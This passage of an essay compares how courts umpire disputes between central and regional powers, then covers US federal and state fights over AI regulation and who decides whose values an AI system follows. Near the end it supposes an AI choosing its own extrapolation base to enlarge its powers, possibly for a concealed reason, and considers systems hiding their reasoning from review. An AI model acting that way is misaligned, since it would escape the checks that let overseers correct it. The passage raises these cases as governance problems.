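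Justice Victor Windeyer gave a different explanation in 1971. He thought the judges of 1920 had read the constitution in light of a growing sense that Australians were one people. If so, the court was following a change in the country, though it also gave that change legal force without approval in a referendum.

The High Court used the same method in *Work Choices* in 2006. A conservative federal government had replaced much of the states' employment law, relying on its power over trading, financial and foreign corporations. Five states and several unions sued. The court upheld the law by five votes to two and refused to read the power more narrowly for the sake of a balance between the levels. Voters had repeatedly rejected referendums to give the federal parliament wider powers over employment, but the majority gave those results no weight.

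The states' opposition was partly partisan. All of them had Labor governments in 2006, and by 2010, after Labor had won federal office, every state except Western Australia had voluntarily handed over most of its remaining power to regulate private employers. The case also fits the theory of Bednar and colleagues, because the federal government of 2006 controlled both houses of parliament, which is unusual in Australia. But two rulings for the centre under strong governments are weak evidence for it, since a court that always favoured the centre would have made them too.

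Since 1947, Australia's High Court has kept one firm limit on federal power, which is that federal law may not interfere too far with a state's ability to function as a government. This protects the states as institutions but does not reserve any subject for them to govern.

### Tobacco advertising in the EU

Aroney and Kincaid note that the Court of Justice almost always upholds EU laws. The best-known exception is the *Tobacco Advertising* judgment of October 2000. This record is surprising because the Commission, the European Parliament and the member governments share power, so they would struggle to retaliate if the Court restrained the centre.

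In 1998 the Union banned nearly all advertising and sponsorship of tobacco products. The treaty ruled out harmonising national laws simply to protect health, so the Union relied on its power to improve the internal market. Germany, which other governments had outvoted, asked the Court to annul the ban.

The Court annulled the directive banning tobacco advertising. It held that the treaty gave the Union no general power to regulate the market, and that a law must genuinely remove obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition. A common rule on advertising in magazines might do that, because magazines cross borders, but banning tobacco advertisements on posters, ashtrays and hotel parasols did nothing to help trade in those products.

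The Union adopted a narrower ban in 2003, covering mainly the press, radio, online services and the sponsorship of cross-border events. Germany sued again and lost in 2006. Because of the first judgment, poster and cinema advertising stayed with the member states. But EU lawyers also learned from that judgment to justify the next law by describing obstacles to trade in the terms the Court had used.

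In November 2025 the Court again limited EU legislation, in a case that Denmark brought against a directive on minimum wages. It annulled two provisions that interfered directly with how states set pay but left most of the directive in force. Twenty-five years after *Tobacco Advertising*, the Court evidently still enforces limits on EU legislation, but rarely.

### Why counting wins misleads

A low rate of annulments may mean that a court is biased, or that lawmakers know its limits and respect them. A high rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose a central government could pass ten laws, each reaching further into the states' powers than the last. A neutral court would uphold the first five, while a court that favours the centre would uphold the first eight. The states sue only when the result is in doubt, so they take laws five and six to the neutral court and laws eight and nine to the biased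 one. They win half their cases in each court, although the biased court lets three more laws stand. If the government drops every law it expects the court to strike down, neither court will annul anything.

How strongly Belgium's Constitutional Court seems to favour the federal level depends on how its rulings are counted. Popelier reports that the court found a violation in 38 per cent of disputes over regional and community laws and 29 per cent of those over federal laws, a modest gap. But it faulted about three regional or community laws for every federal one, mainly because federal laws made up only 30.5 per cent of the laws in dispute. In its first years, from 1985 to 1988, the court had found a violation in almost half of all cases. Lawmakers then had little case law to guide them, and the later decline may mean only that they learned what the court would accept.

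Wins also differ in importance. *Engineers* changed how judges read every federal power, and many small victories for the states would not make up for it. A defeat for the centre may matter little if the centre can soon pass a similar law, as the EU did on tobacco.

### A design that could settle it

A convincing study would start with proposed laws, including those that governments abandoned or rewrote on legal advice, rather than with judgments. Much of that advice stays secret for decades, but archives eventually release some of it. Constitutional lawyers could grade how far each proposal departed from the constitutional text, without knowing what happened to it. Researchers could then compare how proposals with the same grade fared under different umpires.

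Researchers would also need countries that changed their umpire. Canada replaced the Privy Council with its own Supreme Court as its final court of appeal in 1949. Australia would make a reasonable control, because its constitution already kept most disputes over the limits of federal and state power away from the Privy Council. If equally doubtful federal laws survived more often after 1949 in Canada but not in Australia, the change of court would be a likely cause. If survival rose equally in both, economic integration or a shared change in legal opinion would be more plausible. A single comparison could still mislead, so researchers would have to repeat it wherever a federation has changed how it chooses its judges.

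An experiment could test for bias more directly. Researchers could give retired judges the same invented dispute, telling half that the central government claimed the power and the other half that a province did. If the centre won more often on identical facts, the judges would be favouring it. The experiment would not reproduce the pressures on a sitting court, but it would remove the effect of governments choosing which cases to litigate, which distorts every count of real judgments.

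## Washington and the states on who regulates AI

In the United States, the federal government and the states are disputing which of them may regulate artificial intelligence. By December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on AI, while the states had passed many. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of political safeguards would expect senators to protect the states in this way. President Donald Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress.

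### The executive order and the task force

Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to the order, fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups. It also claims that some states make companies build ideological bias into their models, citing a Colorado law as an example, and that some regulate business beyond their borders.

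The order directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and to deny states that have them part of a federal broadband fund. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when that law overrides state AI laws. It also directed the attorney general, then Pam Bondi, to set up a task force to challenge state laws, which she did on 9 January 2026. Her memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), lists interference with interstate commerce and conflict with federal regulations among the grounds for suing.

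The executive order did not displace any state law. The Constitution makes federal laws and treaties supreme over state law, but an executive order is an instruction from the president to officials who work for him, and it does not bind state legislators. Congress could override the states by statute, as it did when it stopped them from regulating airline fares. A commentary on Mondaq points out that the order does not change anyone's legal duties until the Justice Department sues and a court grants an injunction.

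A federal agency can override state law only if Congress has given it that power. On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted to seek comments on a statement that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The FTC's theory is that a company cannot obey both the federal ban on deceptive business practices and a state law that makes it alter a model's truthful answers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law.

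A state law that forced companies to deceive people would give way to the federal ban on deception, whatever the FTC said about it. But it is doubtful that an adjustment for fairness counts as deception. A ranking of job applicants is a prediction about how they will perform, and often there is no true ranking for the adjustment to falsify. Federal judges would decide this for themselves, since they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The FTC's example was also out of date, because Colorado had already repealed the law, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

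In October Bondi's successor, Todd Blanche, merged her task force into a larger one that deals mainly with criminals and foreign states that misuse AI. The new body took over the old one's open cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

### Bills in Congress

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI. States would keep their general fraud laws, their protections for children and their control over where data centres go (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026).

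Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill on 4 June. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. States could still regulate how people use AI within their borders. The largest developers would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the transparency and audit rules would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

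In July the same two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it would bar states from imposing new requirements for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan proposed making the bill a minimum standard that would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by 1 December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

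If federal law set only a minimum standard, the courts would have to decide whether a state law was stricter, unless Congress gave that job to someone else. The comparison is easy if a state requires incident reports within one day and the federal law allows three. It is much harder if the state requires fewer audits than the federal law but makes companies publish the results.

### Colorado's law and xAI's suit

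Colorado's SB24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from "algorithmic discrimination", which the law defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, sex or age. They also had to tell their business customers about the risks and report any discrimination they discovered to the state attorney general within ninety days. Every year, businesses had to assess the impact of the systems they used. The definition excluded efforts to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

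Polis signed the law with reservations, warning that a patchwork of state rules could hamper innovation. A few weeks later he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor said they hoped to encourage a national framework, not create one of fifty separate state frameworks. Colorado's leaders therefore largely agreed with Washington about which level of government should regulate AI. But Weiser also said he would challenge Trump's order if the administration withheld money from Colorado because of the law.

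xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes two main arguments. The first is about free speech. xAI says that it makes editorial choices when it selects training data for its model, Grok, and decides which answers to reward, and that Colorado would force it to change those choices. The second is about interstate commerce. The law applied whenever a system affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer was, and xAI is based in California with no office in Colorado. The company also called the law vague and objected to the exemption for diversity on equal protection grounds.

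The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April with only an equal protection claim, which has two counts, according to the National Law Review. In the first, the department argues that the law treats statistical disparities as discrimination, so companies will discriminate by adjusting their systems by race or sex to remove those disparities. In the second, it argues that the exemption openly permits unequal treatment. Colorado could answer the first count by pointing out that its definition covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact, and that a developer can look for a less biased model without sorting applicants by race.

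The department made no commerce claim, although Trump had ordered the task force to bring such claims. This may be because it joined the case under a federal law that lets the United States enter private equal protection cases of general public importance. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows that the judge admitted the department on that basis.

Weiser agreed not to enforce the law for now. A court order of 27 April bars him from acting on any violation that occurs up to fourteen days after the court decides xAI's request for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session. xAI must file that request within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules.

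Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the yearly assessments and the reports to the attorney general, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). From January 2027, developers must tell business customers what a system is for, what kinds of data trained it and what its limitations are. A bank that uses such a system to help decide on loans must tell applicants. If the bank refuses an applicant, it must explain the decision within thirty days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review by a person who can overrule the system.

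EPIC thinks the replacement may make some or all of the claims in the suit moot, but the suit remains open and no court has ruled on the constitutional claims. Colorado adopted its rules in the second half of November, so xAI's deadline probably falls in the second half of December, but Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) warns that the company may not file. If it doesn't, the order gives no date from which Weiser could start enforcing the law. The litigation probably added to the pressure on Colorado's legislators, but they had been trying to revise the law since 2024.

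### What Ross left of the commerce argument

The Supreme Court has long held that Congress's commerce power limits what states may do even when Congress has passed no law on a subject, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. The doctrine is strictest about protectionism, so Colorado could not, for example, tax Californian AI systems more heavily than its own. But SB24-205 applied the same rules to developers from every state, so xAI had to rely on two weaker branches of the doctrine.

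In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), the Supreme Court set out a balancing test: a state law that treats local and outside businesses alike stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive in relation to its local benefits. Arizona had ordered a melon grower to pack its fruit in the state. The grower already had a packing plant just across the border in California and would have had to build another for about $200,000. The Court ruled for the grower because the benefit to Arizona, a better reputation for its melons, did not justify that burden. xAI invokes this test, arguing that it might have to retrain Grok for the whole country in return for speculative benefits in Colorado.

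The other branch concerned laws that in practice control business in other states. The Supreme Court cut it back sharply in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Californians eat about 13 per cent of the country's pork but import nearly all of it, so the cost fell mostly on farmers elsewhere. All nine justices agreed that such effects alone do not make a law invalid. They left open a narrower argument against laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state.

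Six justices accepted that courts may still strike down even-handed laws under *Pike*, but the court divided over how to use it. The pork producers lost five to four, even though five justices thought their complaint plausibly alleged a substantial burden. One of those five, Amy Coney Barrett, voted against them because she thought judges could not weigh money against a moral benefit such as the humane treatment of animals.

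*Ross* makes xAI's case difficult. A company that sells in Colorado can expect to follow Colorado's rules, and it is as hard to put a monetary value on less discrimination as on more humane farming. xAI's best example would be a Colorado resident who applies for a job in Nevada with a Nevada employer, since the old law protected residents wherever they were. That example might justify an exception for such cases, but it would not obviously invalidate the law for a bank in Denver.

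Congress can reverse a ruling of this kind by ordinary statute. After the Supreme Court held in 1944 that insurance was interstate commerce, Congress let the states go on regulating and taxing it, and the Court then upheld a South Carolina tax that fell only on insurers from other states. If xAI won its interstate commerce claim, Congress could give Colorado back the power to regulate.

### Whose view of fairness Grok would follow

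xAI says that it designed Grok to seek the truth regardless of ideology, and that compliance would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining the Grok model" to fit Colorado's view of fairness. The claim may be exaggerated. xAI's own complaint explains that developers can change a model's answers with standing instructions or filters, which do not require retraining. The company could perhaps have given Colorado lenders a separately configured version. But it would not always have known when a decision affected a Colorado resident, and it objects to imposed filters as well as to imposed training.

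If Colorado had kept its law and won, its standard might have shaped Grok's answers in other states too, because a separate version for Colorado would cost money. Of the three claims against the law, only xAI's commerce claim is about which level of government decides. If that claim succeeded, Colorado could not impose its standard, but Congress could still impose the same one nationally. A win on free speech would leave the choice with xAI, because the First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states. The department's equal protection claim would also restrict both levels, since the Constitution forbids the federal government as well as the states to discriminate by race.

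### One national rule or fifty

The case for federal regulation is strongest for the models themselves. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so one state's demands can change what everyone gets. People in Ohio cannot vote out Colorado's legislators, and Marshall made the same objection to Maryland's tax on the federal bank. Illinois, California and New York already have separate safety laws for the most advanced models, with different scopes and thresholds, as National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* explains. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, says state rules can also conflict. Some require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. He expects small companies to suffer most.

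The states' case is strongest where AI affects a particular person, such as a tenant refused a flat in Denver. States already regulate most landlords, employers and insurers, and their voters can punish them for doing it badly. States also act sooner than Congress and can try different approaches. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, called three years "a lifetime in AI" when he criticised the proposed freeze. In August, when xAI asked a court to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) argued that an injunction would stop the state from enforcing laws made by its elected and accountable representatives. The Justice Department supported xAI in that case too.

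Despite the lawsuits, the two sides agree in part. Fiefia would have Washington handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. In September, 26 state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to regulate AI development immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). Having Congress regulate development and the states regulate use would suit many of them. But that line is hard to draw. SB24-205, for example, tried to prevent discrimination in local hiring and lending partly by putting duties on the people who build the models.

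Different bodies would settle the different parts of the dispute, and some of their answers would be easier to change than others.

| Issue | Who would settle it | Who could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's free-speech claim | Federal courts | The Supreme Court later, or a constitutional amendment |
| The department's equal protection claim | Federal courts | The Supreme Court later, or a constitutional amendment |
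| xAI's commerce claim | Federal courts | Congress, by statute |
| The FTC's claim that federal law overrides state AI laws | Federal courts | Congress, by statute |
| Whether states may regulate AI development | Congress and the president, by statute | A later Congress |

Trump could veto a bill that let stricter state laws stand. Democrats will hold about 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in January, so they would need many Republican votes to reach the two thirds needed to override a veto. If Congress and the president cannot agree, the states will keep legislating and the courts will rule on their laws one at a time.

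## Who decides whose values an AI system follows

Whichever government ends up regulating AI, its laws will leave many decisions to the systems themselves, and someone has to choose whose values guide those decisions. In the best-known proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that once engineers can control the goals of a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person, it should follow humanity's extrapolated volition. This means acting on what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wished to be, wherever those wishes agreed. The extrapolation base, the people whose wishes count, would be everyone alive when the extrapolation starts.

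### Why everyone alive

The main argument for this base is fairness. Yudkowsky sees no reason why the people who happen to have the job of writing the program should have a bigger say than anyone else. He imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Other people may advise the programmers about Dennis, but the programmers will delete the adviser's own name from any advice. An adviser who cannot ask for the world himself has no reason to recommend giving it to Dennis.

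Yudkowsky then imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled enough to build such a system and careful enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an American Jewish atheist with the same job. The American would ignore them if they told him to obey the Qur'an, so they need advice that he would also want them to follow. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to include the whole world.

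Including everyone should also give people less reason to fight over the program. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, makes this point about people who expect to disagree even after extrapolation. Alice can persuade Carol to favour Alice's wishes over Bob's only if Carol expects to agree with Alice more often. Otherwise, they may as well settle on the option that stands out, including everybody. Agreeing to this will be easier before the system has produced any answers, because nobody yet knows who will lose.

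These arguments work well against Dennis but less well against a town that wants to decide only about its own valley. The principle "Let each town settle its own affairs" doesn't name anyone in particular either, and the al-Qaeda programmers and the atheist might both prefer it to a worldwide decision.

Some people make a similar objection, that each individual's wishes should govern that individual's life. Yudkowsky replies that humanity as a whole could later hand power to individuals, whereas individuals who controlled only their own affairs could never change the rules between them. He could say the same about towns, but the reply assumes that humanity has the right to decide which powers towns get, which the town disputes.

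### What the programmers decide in advance

Yudkowsky admits that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". The programmers still have to write the extrapolation procedure and define what counts as knowing more or becoming a better person. Different definitions might produce different extrapolated values, and each definition would be acceptable under the values it produced, much as a group can have several stable voting rules.

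He tries to keep the programmers' influence small. If their first definition fails, they may try another, but he thinks a team that needs more than three attempts is incompetent. Choosing among three definitions gives them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future, and choosing among sixteen would give them four, where one bit is the information in a single yes-or-no answer. He compares searching for a definition that suits the programmers to gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party.

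Once the procedure works, its result can replace it and change the base. Extrapolated humanity might expand the base to include chimpanzees, for example, or shrink it. Yudkowsky calls it a real possibility that 80 per cent of people would still be selfish after extrapolation and would vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He refuses to prevent this with a bill of rights, because he would then be deciding for everyone. He also expects that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. Extrapolated humanity would therefore have Kompetenz-Kompetenz in Hänel's sense, the power to change the limits of its own power.

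Most constitutions are harder to change than ordinary laws. Yudkowsky leans towards the reverse, requiring compromise over ordinary rules but letting a strong enough majority rewrite the procedure itself. He argues that a requirement to compromise is almost impossible to remove if removing it takes another compromise. A group that starts with a unanimity rule can indeed get stuck with it. But a safeguard that a large majority can remove should not reassure the 20 per cent any more than it would have reassured Calhoun.

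The remaining check is a "Last Judge", someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted outcome before the system acted and could approve or veto it, but not change it. Yudkowsky was unsure whether the plan would need such a person, partly because moral progress can look like disaster in advance. He points out that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000.

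The Last Judge can reject what humanity would want, but cannot choose a different base, such as the people of one town. If the programmers responded to each veto by trying a new base, they and the judge would be choosing the base by elimination, after seeing the result of each one they tried.

### Whose views count

Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that any AI system designed to follow society's views depends on three decisions that designers cannot leave to the system: standing (whose views count), measurement (how the system finds out what those views are) and aggregation (how it combines them). A system can reconsider who has standing, but only by consulting the people who already have it. Baum gives the example of women in the United States and elsewhere, who first gained suffrage because men voted for it. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's hope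 that a base can correct itself, although the women had to wait until the men agreed.

Self-driving cars already raise the question of standing, or whose preferences count. Mersky and Samaras found in 2016 that a car's energy use per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on how its program drove. If the car learns its driving style only from its passengers, it may learn to go fast, because they save time while everyone else shares the pollution. Engineers who train it this way have decided not to count the preferences of people outside the car, even if they think they have only respected their customers' preferences.

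Counting the values of everyone alive still leaves hard cases. Children are one, since about a quarter of the world's people are under fifteen. Future generations may vastly outnumber the living, who tend to care less about the distant future than about their own. If AI systems gain standing and each copy counts once, whoever can make enough copies can outvote humanity. Baum adds that how people are grouped matters, since an American presidential candidate can win the popular vote and still lose.

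A wide base has another risk. Baum quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considered in *Superintelligence* (2014) the possibility that "large segments of humanity have base or evil preferences". If they do, a system that follows everyone's values might do worse than one that follows the values of a well-chosen few. But someone would have to choose those few, and programmers working for al-Qaeda would choose different people than programmers in California would.

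Bostrom also suggested combining conflicting moral theories through an imaginary parliament, where delegates for each theory bargain. Arbital applies this idea to people who disagree. A small group that cares intensely about animals could use most of its influence to protect them, so it would not need to control the system.

The outcome of the bargaining can depend on what happens if it fails. In Bostrom's original version, one delegate chosen at random then becomes dictator. Arbital reports Thomas Cederborg's objection that this rule gives bargaining power to people who want to harm others. Suppose that 1 per cent of people would like to create a hell for everyone else, that this hell is worth −100 to each victim, and that the best future is worth +1. Even if every other dictator would provide the best future, a 99 per cent chance of +1 and a 1 per cent chance of −100 give the others an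 expected value of −0.01. They would do better to accept a future worth 0, so the 1 per cent can demand almost everything in return for not creating the hell.

People who know how an AI system will count views may also try to change the views it counts. Baum warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that they could even alter society's makeup through fertility policy or genocide. A milder method would be to redraw a region's boundaries before the system consults the region.

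Baum concludes that all this weakens the case for following society's views and strengthens the case for giving the system a fixed ethical theory. The first claim is more convincing than the second, because he concedes that following society's views can reduce how much designers impose their own. A designer who chooses only whose views count imposes less than one who also decides what the system should value.

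### Jurisdiction and legitimacy in recent work

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) rely on existing institutions instead of idealized wishes. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, they propose designing AI systems to obey laws made by legitimate institutions, as a minimum on which other methods can build. Legislatures and courts have already settled many questions about who decides what, so a system that follows the law also follows their decisions on those questions.

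An AI system first has to know whose law applies. It might be the law where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, or where the people it affects live. Kolt and colleagues ask who has the authority to choose among these, and name legislators, courts, developers and users as candidates. They expect that in practice the systems themselves will have to work out which law governs each decision, using location data, contracts and databases of local law. They want researchers to test how accurately systems do this. Such tests could catch a system that applied Texan law in Ohio, but they would be less useful where two governments both claim authority, because testers would have no agreed answer to check the system's choice against.

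*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats alignment as mainly a problem of governance. Economists study how a principal, such as an employer, can get an agent to serve her interests. An AI system usually has several principals, including its developer, the company that uses it and the people it affects. It can pursue its stated objective well and transparently and still be misaligned if it serves some of them at the expense of others. In predictive policing, for instance, the communities most affected by the software have the least chance to correct it.

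LaCroix therefore wants ongoing institutional processes that let affected communities contest a system's objectives. This is a demand for procedural legitimacy, meaning that people have more reason to accept a decision if they had a fair chance to influence it. These processes would help the residents under the cameras. But a town and a union can each offer a fair procedure, and someone must still decide which one binds the system.

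A fixed ranking of values does not avoid the problem either. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts universal values at the top, national and industry values below them, and the values of particular organisations at the bottom, with higher layers constraining lower ones. Like the primacy of EU law, this ranking determines which layer prevails in a conflict but not who decides what belongs in each layer. Supporters of the cameras could call safety a universal value, and their opponents could say the same of privacy.

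Nobody in this literature appears to have proposed an arbiter to decide whose values an AI should extrapolate. Yudkowsky chose the group himself, and Baum tells designers that they cannot avoid choosing one.

### What a developer's authority covers

For now, developers make most of these choices. Kolt and colleagues describe how companies train their systems to follow specifications they usually write themselves. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a model spec. The company can settle in advance which instruction its model should follow if, for example, a shop builds an assistant on the model and a customer asks for something the shop has forbidden. It can also rewrite the specification later. Kolt and colleagues criticize companies for often making such choices out of public view and with too little public input.

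Someone needs this kind of authority over a model's conduct, because a model that obeyed whoever spoke to it last would be dangerous. The developer is usually best placed to correct the model's faults, but authority over how a model behaves does not include a right to choose the public it serves. Similarly, a company that makes voting machines controls how they count votes, but this does not entitle it to decide who may vote.

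Developers can reply that they have to choose some default until an authorised body tells them otherwise. That is a fair defence of a temporary choice, but it is weaker when the people affected are not customers. Unlike a shopper who can switch shops if she dislikes an assistant, someone who walks past a camera every day cannot choose which company's model analyses her face.

### Face data from a town's cameras

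Suppose that an AI system runs a town's street cameras and has to decide whether to share face data with police across a union of ten regions. It predicts that, with full information and time to think, 20 per cent of the town would support sharing, 45 per cent of the region and 70 per cent of the union. The result depends on some further assumptions:

- The predictions are accurate, each person counts equally, and sharing needs a majority of whichever public has the decision.
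- The union's founding treaty gives it power over "cross-border crime" and leaves other policing to the regions, which may delegate it to towns.
- Four large regions contain three quarters of the union's people, and 80 per cent of those people support sharing. In the six small regions, including the town's own, average support is 40 per cent and no region has a majority in favour.

The union argues that shared face data would help catch suspects who cross regional borders. The town says the cameras exist to police its own streets.

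While the dispute lasts, an interim rule requires the system to store the face data in the town under seal. The system shares nothing unless a judge releases a named person's records in an emergency, such as a child's disappearance. The rule withholds the data because the town can still send it later, but nobody can reliably recall copies once other police forces have them. However, a suspect may escape in the meantime, and the rule favours the town just as a tie-break would.

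| Who has the last word | What happens | Result | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The union's court | It holds that the power over cross-border crime covers face data, so the union's majority decides | Shared | A narrower reading of the treaty |
| The regions | The region's court rejects that reading, and both region and town oppose sharing | Not shared | The region's court finds the reading defensible |
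| Elected institutions | A chamber with one vote for each region rejects union action by six to four | Not shared | A parliament with seats only by population |
| A mixed panel | Six union judges and six regional judges tie, and ties go to the regions | Not shared | Ties go to the union |
| Nobody | The union orders sharing, the region forbids it, and the interim rule continues | Not shared | The union runs the cameras |

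The predicted wishes are the same in every row, but the rows differ in whose wishes count or whether the system may consult them at all. If the regions have the last word, nobody needs to choose between the region and the town, because both would refuse. But the region's court might be as restrained as the German judges were in *Egenberger*. It would then accept any defensible reading of the treaty, and the union would get its data.

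The row for elected institutions assumes that legislators vote as their extrapolated constituents would. In practice, legislators answer to actual voters, who may know little about face recognition and may be frightened by a recent crime.

The mixed panel is poorly suited to this dispute because it has seats for the union and the regions but none for the town. If the panel sent the decision back to the region, and the region then supported sharing, the town would need a second umpire.

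Constitutional pluralism has a different difficulty: courts can leave a disagreement open for years, but meanwhile the system must either send the data or not. With no one to settle the dispute, the interim rule becomes permanent, and whoever wrote it has in effect decided the dispute. The two levels might still compromise, for example by sharing only the records of people wanted for serious crimes.

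A system built on Yudkowsky's scheme might not share the data even if the union's whole population were the base. He wanted it to require more agreement to make something specific happen than to prevent it, and he thought a strong preference held by 10 per cent might outweigh a weak one held by 60 per cent. The 30 per cent who opposed sharing might therefore prevail if they cared much more than the 70 per cent who supported it. Yudkowsky added that these rules might not belong in the starting procedure, so they don't reliably protect the minority.

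### Who picks the base

Letting the system choose which public to follow would be the quickest solution, but it would give the system Kompetenz-Kompetenz, because its choice between the town and the union would determine what it was allowed to do. Suppose its developers had trained it to reduce crime. It might choose the union for the respectable reason that criminals travel, but outsiders could not easily tell whether this was its actual reason or it had chosen the union because the union's majority would let it share the data.

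The German constitutional court needed the Bundestag and the Bundesbank to carry out its 2020 ruling, but an AI system that both chose the base and ran the cameras would need no one else's cooperation to enforce its choice. If it could also rewrite the base, as under Yudkowsky's plan, it would hold both the judicial form of Kompetenz-Kompetenz and the older, legislative form.

AI systems will probably have to make some provisional choices of this kind, as Kolt and colleagues expect them to do with jurisdiction. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2025) compares AI models to judges, since both extend past examples to new cases and need values when the examples support several answers. The comparison suggests some limits on these choices, because a trial judge explains her decision and a higher court can reverse it. An AI system could likewise apply written criteria for choosing a base, record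 its reasons and wait for an outside body to confirm the choice. Arbitrators already rule on their own jurisdiction in roughly this way.

Another idea is to ask the extrapolated people which level should decide, but each group may choose its own level. If 85 per cent of the town chose the town, 60 per cent of the region chose the region and 65 per cent of the union chose the union, the system would still need a rule for whose answer counted.

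The exception is when majorities in every group choose the same level. If 85 per cent of the town, 60 per cent of the region and 55 per cent of the union instead wanted the town to decide, the system would get the same answer whichever group it asked, so nobody would have to pick a base first. Groups that disagreed about the level could also settle the case by agreeing on an umpire.

Even this exception depends on someone having already decided that a majority was enough and that only the town, the region and the union were candidates. People from a neighbouring town who commute past the cameras might say that their town should have been a candidate too.

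If the candidates disagree, a human umpire has to choose. An umpire who already knows that the figures are 20, 45 and 70 per cent can choose the result by choosing the base, so it would be safer for the umpire to name the base, with reasons, before the system reveals any figures. A separate Last Judge could then look at the outcome and veto a disaster. Each veto would have to either send the same base back for a new extrapolation or stop the project, because reopening the choice of base would bring back the temptation to choose it for its result.

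### Where the legal comparison fails

Roscoe Filburn, Flaminio Costa and the man Ajos dismissed could all go to court, but an extrapolated public exists only as a prediction, so it cannot sue or complain that the system has predicted its views wrongly. The real residents can object, but the operator can always reply that they would agree if they knew more.

Yudkowsky saw this danger among human beings. He wrote that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow a man's volition while the man protests. He thought a superintelligence called for different precautions, since people extrapolate badly and like to meddle. But he also guessed that it would harm people if the system argued with them or even showed its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. Hiding the reasoning would make review nearly impossible, since a town that could not see how the system arrived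 at 20 per cent could not show that the true figure was 60.

An advocate for each candidate public might help. Baum discusses proxies for people who cannot speak for themselves, such as future generations. A court could give the town's advocate access to the system's data and methods, and the advocate could then expose a biased sample or a faulty assumption. Some errors would still be impossible to prove, though, because nobody could call the better-informed residents as witnesses.

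Legal errors can do terrible harm, but later judges or voters can usually change the rule. The US Supreme Court overruled *Hammer* after twenty-three years, which was too late for many children in the mills but still helped others. If a superintelligence wrongly excluded a fifth of humanity from the people whose values it follows, nobody might have the power to put them back. The cameras pose a smaller version of this problem because a later ruling could stop the sharing but could not ensure that every police force deleted the faces it already had. An umpire should have to rule on decisions like these before the system acts.

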